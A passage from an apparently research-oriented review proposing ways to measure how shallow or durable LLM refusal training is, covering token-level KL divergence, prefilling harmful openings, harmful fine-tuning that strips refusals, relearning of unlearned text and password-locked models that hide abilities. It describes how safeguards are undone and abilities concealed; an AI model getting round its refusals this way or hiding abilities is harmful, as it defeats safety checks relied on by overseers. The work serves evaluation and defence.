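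The angle doesn't show whether a model has become more or less likely to refuse, though. In the study of probe transfer, the safety direction also turned by up to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, which included instruction-tuned chat models. The chat models had presumably become more likely to refuse. *RefusalGuard* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly harmful requests activate the refusal region and treating a drop as a sign of damage. This measure shows whether activation rose or fell, but base models may score highly on it without refusing anything.

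*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* also measured a simpler quantity, the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, which tracked the loss of refusal much better. Across five models, harmful fine-tuning lowered this probability from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. With the protective method, it ended between 0.34 and 0.77. Measuring it requires no probe because it comes from the model's output probabilities.

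### Which words of a reply change

Output probabilities can also show where in a reply safety training has its effect. Take a harmful request and a fixed reply. At each position, give the base and aligned models the request and the reply so far, and compare their probabilities for the next token. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*v*) log[*P*(*v*)/*Q*(*v*)].

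Here *P* is the aligned model's probability for a token *v*, *Q* is the base model's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. *D* is zero if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose a reply can only begin with "I" or "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Using natural logarithms, *D* is 0.9 log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If, later in the reply, the aligned model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives each 0.5, *D* is only about 0.02.

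Qi and colleagues made this comparison on harmful answers to 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, which is the basis for the second sense of "shallow". One consequence is that when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1 percent of the time.

They suggest the training data are partly responsible. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, so the model is never trained to stop halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals rarely produces a harmful continuation for the training to penalize.

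Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more mathematical explanation. Autoregressive consistency is their term for a model's tendency to continue a text the way it began. Once a reply starts with "I cannot help with", even a base model can finish the refusal, so the model has little left to learn about the later words. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore about 20 times as large for a token with a *p* of 0.01 as for one with a *p* of 0.95.

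Their theorem covers an idealized case in which the base model gives every later token of a reply a probability above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of its later predictions to changes in the weights is then at most *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. As ε approaches zero, training leaves those predictions almost unchanged. This holds for ordinary fine-tuning and for training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

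Real models are much less certain of each word. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each word of refusals and harmful answers. The averages rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off, and they argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language. With an ε of 0.5, √(2ε) is 1, so the limit no longer rules anything out, and the average push would fall only by about half. The mechanism is plausible, but it is probably not enough without the gaps in the training data that Qi and colleagues describe.

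Training can reach further into a reply. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, took three models whose refusals had been removed and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, ordered from easy to hard. For each word of an unsafe reply, they calculated its suppression:

log(probability before training) − log(probability after training).

At positions 20 to 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the new method. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical unsafe word became about 27 times less likely with standard training and about 8,100 times less likely with the new method. These figures don't show where the probability went, and a model could switch to different unsafe words. However, the models did become better at recovering from a harmful opening. In tests of this, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 60.0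 percent of the time with standard training and 23.5 percent with the new method.

### Does depth within a reply predict durability?

If refusals depend on a few opening words, it makes sense that a little further training would undo them. Qi and colleagues found some support for this. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which increased the divergence from the base model at later positions. The new model kept its refusals better when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke them, though less completely in several cases. But the new model had also received extra safety training, which alone might have made its refusals more durable. A fair control would be a model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals.

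Another of their experiments suggests that depth isn't a good predictor. They fine-tuned two chat models on several datasets and counted the harmful answers, and also repeated this with Llama using their restrained form of fine-tuning.

| Later training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama, opening tokens restrained | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
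| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% |

Llama and Gemma were both shallow, in that safety training had mainly changthe opening words of their replies. Yet fine-tuning on conversation summaries removed a large part of Llama's safety and hardly affected Gemma's. Two models are a tiny sample, but the difference is big enough to show that how far safety training reaches into a reply doesn't reliably predict what harmless fine-tuning will do.

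The restrained version also kept its refusals without becoming any deeper. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) takes a related approach by finding the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the base and aligned models and protecting them during fine-tuning. How long refusals last therefore seems to depend on how later training affects a few important tokens.

An early decision can be part of a model's design. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write a short assessment and a decision before each reply. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe, even before training. For a model like this, a large divergence near the start is a sign that the design works.

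Kumar and colleagues tested their models on new requests and on attacks, but not after further fine-tuning. A simple follow-up would be to fine-tune the standard and deeper versions on the same harmless data and check whether the extra suppression at positions 20 to 100 makes refusals persist through more fine-tuning.

### A memorized passage, word by word

The same comparison could show how an aligned model suppresses its recall of a book, though none of the studies described so far has tried this. A researcher would give the base and aligned models a memorized passage and calculate at each word how much less likely the aligned model is to continue correctly.

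The sum of these differences over the passage is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities of reciting it. Probabilistic extraction already provides that sum, but it doesn't show how the suppression is spread over the passage.

Sampling whole passages can give two models the same score even when safety training has changed them differently. Suppose the base model recites a 50-token passage half of the time and two aligned models each recite it one time in 2,000. In one aligned model, safety training has made only the first token less likely, so if we supply that token, the model recites the rest at least half of the time. In the other, safety training has made every token about 13 percent less likely, and supplying the first makes almost no difference.

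The pattern of probabilities could help identify the cause of the suppression. If the model refuses or no longer tends to continue text, the probabilities should drop at the beginning and then recover. Training against recitation might produce a drop after a long correct stretch, as Chen and colleagues suspect ParaPO does. A new writing style would lower the probabilities wherever the author's word choice differs from the model's. Forgetting might do the same, so the method probably couldn't distinguish those two causes.

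Readings taken inside the model could also measure suppression that sampling can't detect. If one aligned model recites a passage with a probability of 10^−8 and another with 10^−20, both will score zero in any practical number of tries. The readings would still show a large difference between the two models, and would show whether later training had reduced it.

Taking logarithms of the chances would also stop the recovery fraction from depending on the number of tries. In the earlier example, the base model had a 10 percent chance of reciting a passage, the aligned model 0.1 percent and the retrained model 1 percent, so the recovery fraction is 50 percent on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale is still somewhat arbitrary.

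The measure would need a control with unseen text, because chat training can make all ordinary text less likely. Arditi and colleagues measured how well chat models predict documents from the Pile without the usual chat format. The average loss per token was 2.348 for Llama 3 8B and 5.975 for Gemma 7B, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 10 percent and 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the models divide text into tokens differently. Even so, Gemma could easily assign a novel a low probability because the chat format is missing, rather than because of anything specific to that novel.

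In the same measurements, removing the refusal direction changed the loss only from 2.348 to 2.362 for Llama and from 5.975 to 5.963 for Gemma. The refusal direction therefore doesn't seem to be what makes ordinary documents so improbable for Gemma. Most of the documents were probably not memorized, so this doesn't settle whether refusals suppress recitation. Scoring memorized passages in the same altered models would be a much better test.

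### Access, cost and what can go wrong

| | Verbatim recall | Probes and directions | Probabilities at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Outputs, plus a base model for the scale | Internal activations | Probabilities for supplied text, from both models |
| Material | Memorized passages and unseen controls | A few hundred labelled requests | Fixed replies or passages, and controls |
| Computation | Up to 100 outputs per excerpt | One pass through the model per request | One pass per text and model |
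| Main risk | Better access to memory looks like weaker refusals | The signal remains after refusals have gone | Changes in style or format look like changes in safety |

The internal methods take much less compute where they are possible. For the proposed comparison, each model only has to read the passages, which takes less compute than generating new text.

Access is the main obstacle. Outsiders can't see the activations of a closed chat product, and its interface may not give probabilities for text they supply. Verbatim recall can still work on such a product, and the developer could use any of these methods.

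With every recall test, a researcher with an open model could also measure the probability that the model opens with a refusal when it receives a harmful request, which takes little compute. If recall rises sharply after later training and this probability stays the same, weaker refusals are probably not the reason. The check would miss models that avoid harm without refusing, such as the probe-trained ones described earlier.

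## How could the measure be checked against models whose state is known?

Nobody knows how much of GPT-4o's refusal training remains after fine-tuning on novels, so experiments on that model can't show whether recall measures it accurately. Researchers could better check the measure on a model they built themselves, because they would know which passages it saw and how hard they trained it to withhold them. None of the studies described so far ran this check, but research on memorization, unlearning and hidden abilities has produced many of the methods it would need.

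### Twin models with and without the text

The cleanest way to tell whether a model has memorized a passage is to compare it with a model trained on everything except that passage. The Stanford AI Lab points out that this is usually too expensive, because it means training a second model from scratch. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs in *Hubble*, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair learned from ordinary web text, and the other from the same text with extra documents inserted.

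The insertions included 1,000-character passages from popular and obscure Project Gutenberg books and from recent Wikipedia articles, along with biographies, chat logs and test questions. The researchers inserted each one a random number of times, from zero to 256. Before inserting anything, they searched the web text for this material and removed 7,540 overlapping documents. The insertions made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller training set and didn't harm the models' general abilities.

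A pair like this provides a true chance floor, because researchers can test the twin without the insertions on the same passages. Using unseen books as controls always leaves some doubt about whether they are equally easy to guess. The table shows how well the 8-billion-parameter models' token probabilities distinguish the obscure-book passages that the researchers inserted from passages they left out. Scores are AUCs, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

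| Copies inserted | Model that saw them | Twin that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.495 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.540 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.545 |

The twin was not trained on any of the passages, so its scores differ from 0.5 only by chance, and they go as high as 0.545. The score of 0.539 for passages inserted once is therefore no evidence of memorization.

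Passages randomly assigned zero copies provide another baseline, this one from the model trained on the insertions. The two baselines can differ. Models trained on the inserted biographies also gave higher probabilities to biographies they hadn't seen, presumably because they had learned the format. Similarly, a fine-tuned model can match more novels because it has learned to write like a novelist.

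Even with a careful design, text from supposedly unseen questions can enter the training data. On one set of language questions, the models with insertions answered more than half of the unseen questions correctly, while their twins without insertions scored almost zero. Wei and colleagues found that many questions shared a first sentence, so copies of that sentence had entered the training data with other questions. They concluded that this set was of no use for their purpose.

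The pairs can also show how much memory a recitation test misses. An 8-billion-parameter model was given 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and had to produce the next 100 exactly. Exact recitation rose above the baseline only for passages inserted into the training data at least 16 times, but token probabilities showed memory of passages inserted only four times.

Some recited words come from general knowledge of the language. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) made a pair of models that takes less compute to make, by continuing to train one partly trained model with and without inserted text. The version that had not seen the text still correctly predicted about 25 percent of the tokens that the other version recited. A recited passage can still be strong evidence of memory, but the share of words recited overstates how much the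 model had to remember, because about a quarter of them are easy to guess.

The Hubble models are also useful for studying forgetting. Some of the smaller ones were trained on the insertions only in the first quarter of pretraining, and by the end they no longer showed signs of having memorized them. A sound measure of refusal training should distinguish this forgetting from suppression. That may be hard, because forgotten material can leave traces. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech recognition models that learned German, switched entirely to French, and later relearned German faster than models that had never been exposed to it.

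Wei and colleagues' pairs of models let us know what text each model was trained on, but none of the models were trained to refuse. Someone would have to add that training before using the pairs to check the measure.

### Text that researchers tried to remove

In unlearning studies, researchers take a model that can recite a passage, train it to suppress the passage until it no longer recites it, and then train it on something else. If the model recites the passage again and the new data didn't contain it, the passage must have survived in the weights.

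Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat until it had memorized an excerpt from the fifth Harry Potter novel, then used unlearning to suppress it. They then trained the model on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt. Given the first halves of 15 chunks of 80 words, the retrained model continued them much more faithfully than the unlearned model had, and sometimes word for word. The test is small, and its score, Rouge-L, counts words in the right order even when there are gaps between them, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery was verbatim.

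In another experiment, the researchers checked whether the new training data could have supplied the answers. They used invented authors whose books exist only in a test dataset. After training on related questions, a model that had learned about all the books and then unlearned some of them recovered 20 to 40 percent of the unlearned titles, while a model that had never seen those titles produced none of them. Tests of recall after fine-tuning on novels need a similar control.

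Retraining could recover more than 70 percent of the targets after light unlearning, and heavier unlearning made recovery harder. A measure of shallowness should show this pattern, but the pattern could arise either because heavier unlearning suppressed the text more durably or because it destroyed more of it.

How quickly unlearned text returns also depends on how well the model memorized it. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was followed by "Mark" between one and seven times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony".

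| Amount of retraining | Recovered if the pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Every column starts from zero and gets the same amount of retraining, yet recovery ranges from none to complete. The model had probably hardly learned the pair it saw once, so that pair's low recovery is not good evidence of durable suppression. A fair test should therefore compare suppression only across passages that the model memorized equally well, which Hubble makes possible because the number of copies is known.

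The choice of retraining data can change the result as much as the choice of passage. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave each dataset the same number of training steps and measured recovery after every step. Most of the advantage commonly attributed to text on the same topic disappeared. Earlier comparisons had given larger datasets more steps. In a Harry Potter test, even meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as related text.

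Yoon and colleagues then tried to recover the names of invented authors using two sets of questions. One set asked about the same authors' birthplaces. The other asked for different authors' names, so it matched only the form of the original questions. The second set consistently recovered more. They conclude that similar sentence structure is the main cause. That may be right, but the model had also unlearned the birthplace questions and not the questions about other authors, so the two sets differed in more than form.

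Recovery in these experiments often peaked partway through retraining and then fell. A single measurement at the end could miss the peak, which is another reason to plot the recovery fraction as a curve.

The choice of retraining data can also affect rankings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares unlearning methods by how much a model recovers after retraining. One method did best in every comparison when the retraining data mixed deleted and retained examples, but the ranking was less stable when the data contained only one kind. A measure of refusal training would be of little use if its ranking of the same models changed with the retraining data.

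Unlearning can also look durable because the model is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes retraining 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Two regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on questions about that knowledge. The versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, because they could no longer do most tasks. Recall scores therefore need to be read alongside a test of general ability.

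Changing the prompt can sometimes recover unlearned text without any retraining. In the Stanford unlearning tests by Huang and colleagues, altered prompts raised the share of sequences recited in full from 22 to 56 percent for two of the three methods. A researcher who used only the original prompt before retraining and a slightly different one afterwards could mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of retraining.

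### Abilities behind a password

Unlearning leaves some doubt about how much of the text survives. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed most of this doubt for abilities such as programming. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Anyone with the password can confirm that the model still has the ability.

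The researchers then fine-tuned the models on good answers to prompts that didn't contain the password. For programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden ability. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have undone the lock. For multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred examples. Training on one area of mathematics restored ability in the others, much as training on Murakami restored recall of other authors.

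The researchers also compared locks of different strength, using tiny models that learned to apply simple functions to short strings of numbers. This is the closest any of this work comes to the check needed for the recall measure. If the lock was part of a model's training from the start, unlocking the model took two to four times as much data as when the researchers had added the lock afterwards. Locks added with more data were also harder to undo. At least in this simple setting, the amount of training needed to undo a lock therefore reflected how strongly the researchers had trained it.

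That study did not measure recitation or refusals, and a locked model gives poor answers instead of declining. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a password can create a much simpler rule than the ones that hide abilities in ordinary models. Suppression in ordinary models may be harder to undo or may fail in a less orderly way.

Recall is hard to interpret after later training, because the model may have forgotten some passages while also becoming worse at suppressing the rest. A password could help separate these effects. Suppose researchers train a model to recite certain passages only when the prompt contains a password. At first it recites 80 percent of them with the password and 5 percent without it. After later training, it recites 40 percent with the password and 20 percent without it. The drop from 80 to 40 percent reflects forgetting. Recall without the password has risen by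 only 15 points, but it has gone from about 6 percent of recall with the password to half, which reflects weaker suppression. This would work only if the model still recognized the password after later training, which researchers could check with a separate task that requires the same password.

### A full test

The test below is a proposal. It combines these designs and adds the refusals that they lack.

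1. **Choose the passages.** Take a Hubble pair and select passages inserted 64 or 256 times that the model can recite, along with similar passages that it never saw. Set half of the inserted passages aside so that the refusal training never mentions them.
2. **Teach both twins to follow instructions.** Use examples without refusals, and measure recall again. Any drop at this stage has nothing to do with refusal training.
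3. **Add refusals at five strengths.** Train copies of both twins to decline requests for recitation and harmful requests, using more examples for each higher strength. Keep one copy without any refusals. Train another to avoid memorized wording without refusing, as in training against recitation. In a few copies, make one kind of refusal strong and the other weak.
4. **Train every copy further.** Use several kinds of data, such as public-domain novels, factual questions, computer code and a set that includes harmful answers. Search all of it for the test passages first. Give each kind the same number of updates.
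5. **Measure four things at several points.** These are recall, refusals of recitation requests, refusals of harmful requests, and general ability. Measure recall both by asking for a passage directly and by giving its opening, with the same prompts each time.
6. **Compare the rankings.** Check whether the copies with the weakest refusal training regain the most recall, and whether they also lose the most refusals of harmful requests.

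The copies at all five strengths should refuse almost every request before the later training starts. If the weakest copy already complied with half of them, recall would rank it correctly from the start, and the test would not measure durability.

Five strengths are better than four because a correct ranking is less likely to be luck. With four models, 4 of the 24 possible rankings are either correct or have just one neighbouring pair swapped, so guessing would produce one of them about 17 percent of the time. With five models, it is 5 of 120, or about 4 percent. Researchers should also repeat each run with the examples in a different order.

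The measure would pass if ordering the models by recall gave the correct order of the five strengths for every kind of later training, and if a given amount of recovered recall always came with about the same drop in refusals of harmful requests. The copy without refusals should gain little or no recall from the same training. If it gained as much as the others, practice at reciting would explain the recovery, and the measure would fail.

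The measure would also fail if recall depended more on the kind of later training than on the strength of the refusals. Someone testing a real product doesn't know that strength in advance, so they couldn't tell whether high recall came from weak refusals or from the novels used in the later training. And low recall would be falsely reassuring if harmful answers had become common.

The copies with one strong and one weak kind of refusal are probably the hardest test for the measure to pass. If recall tracks only how strongly a model refuses recitation requests, it doesn't measure refusal training in general. It could still appear to do so in the other copies, because the researchers strengthened both kinds of refusal together. Such a measure might be useful for copyright, but its use would be much narrower.

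Some failed runs should count as inconclusive. If a model's general ability collapses, low recall isn't evidence about its refusals. If the twin that never saw the passages scores higher on recall of them after later training, the score expected by chance has risen, and the researchers need to correct the scores before ranking anything.

| Part of the test | Already done | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
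| Passages with known exposure | Wei and colleagues released the model pairs | Versions that follow instructions and refuse |
| Return of suppressed text | Hu and colleagues recovered unlearned text with related data | The same with refusals instead of unlearning |
| Several known strengths | Greenblatt and colleagues varied the lock in tiny models | Several strengths of refusal in larger models |
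| Equal amounts of later training | Yoon and colleagues matched the number of steps | The same comparison for long passages |
| Recall and refusals in one model | Zhang and Mireshghallah measured both for email addresses | Refusals of harmful requests |

Pretraining, which takes the most computing, is already done. Training one of the 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens took about 7,600 GPU-hours, and anyone can download the trained models. The proposed test needs only fine-tuning and scoring, although five strengths, four kinds of later training and three repetitions make 60 runs before any controls. A laboratory could begin with the 1-billion-parameter pair and the copy without refusals, since a large rise in that copy's recall would be a reason to stop early.

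Passing the check wouldn't guarantee that the measure works on commercial models, which are larger, learn from far more text and go through more complicated safety training. A failure would be more informative, because if recall can't rank five models whose training data and methods researchers know exactly, there is little reason to trust it on a model whose training is secret.
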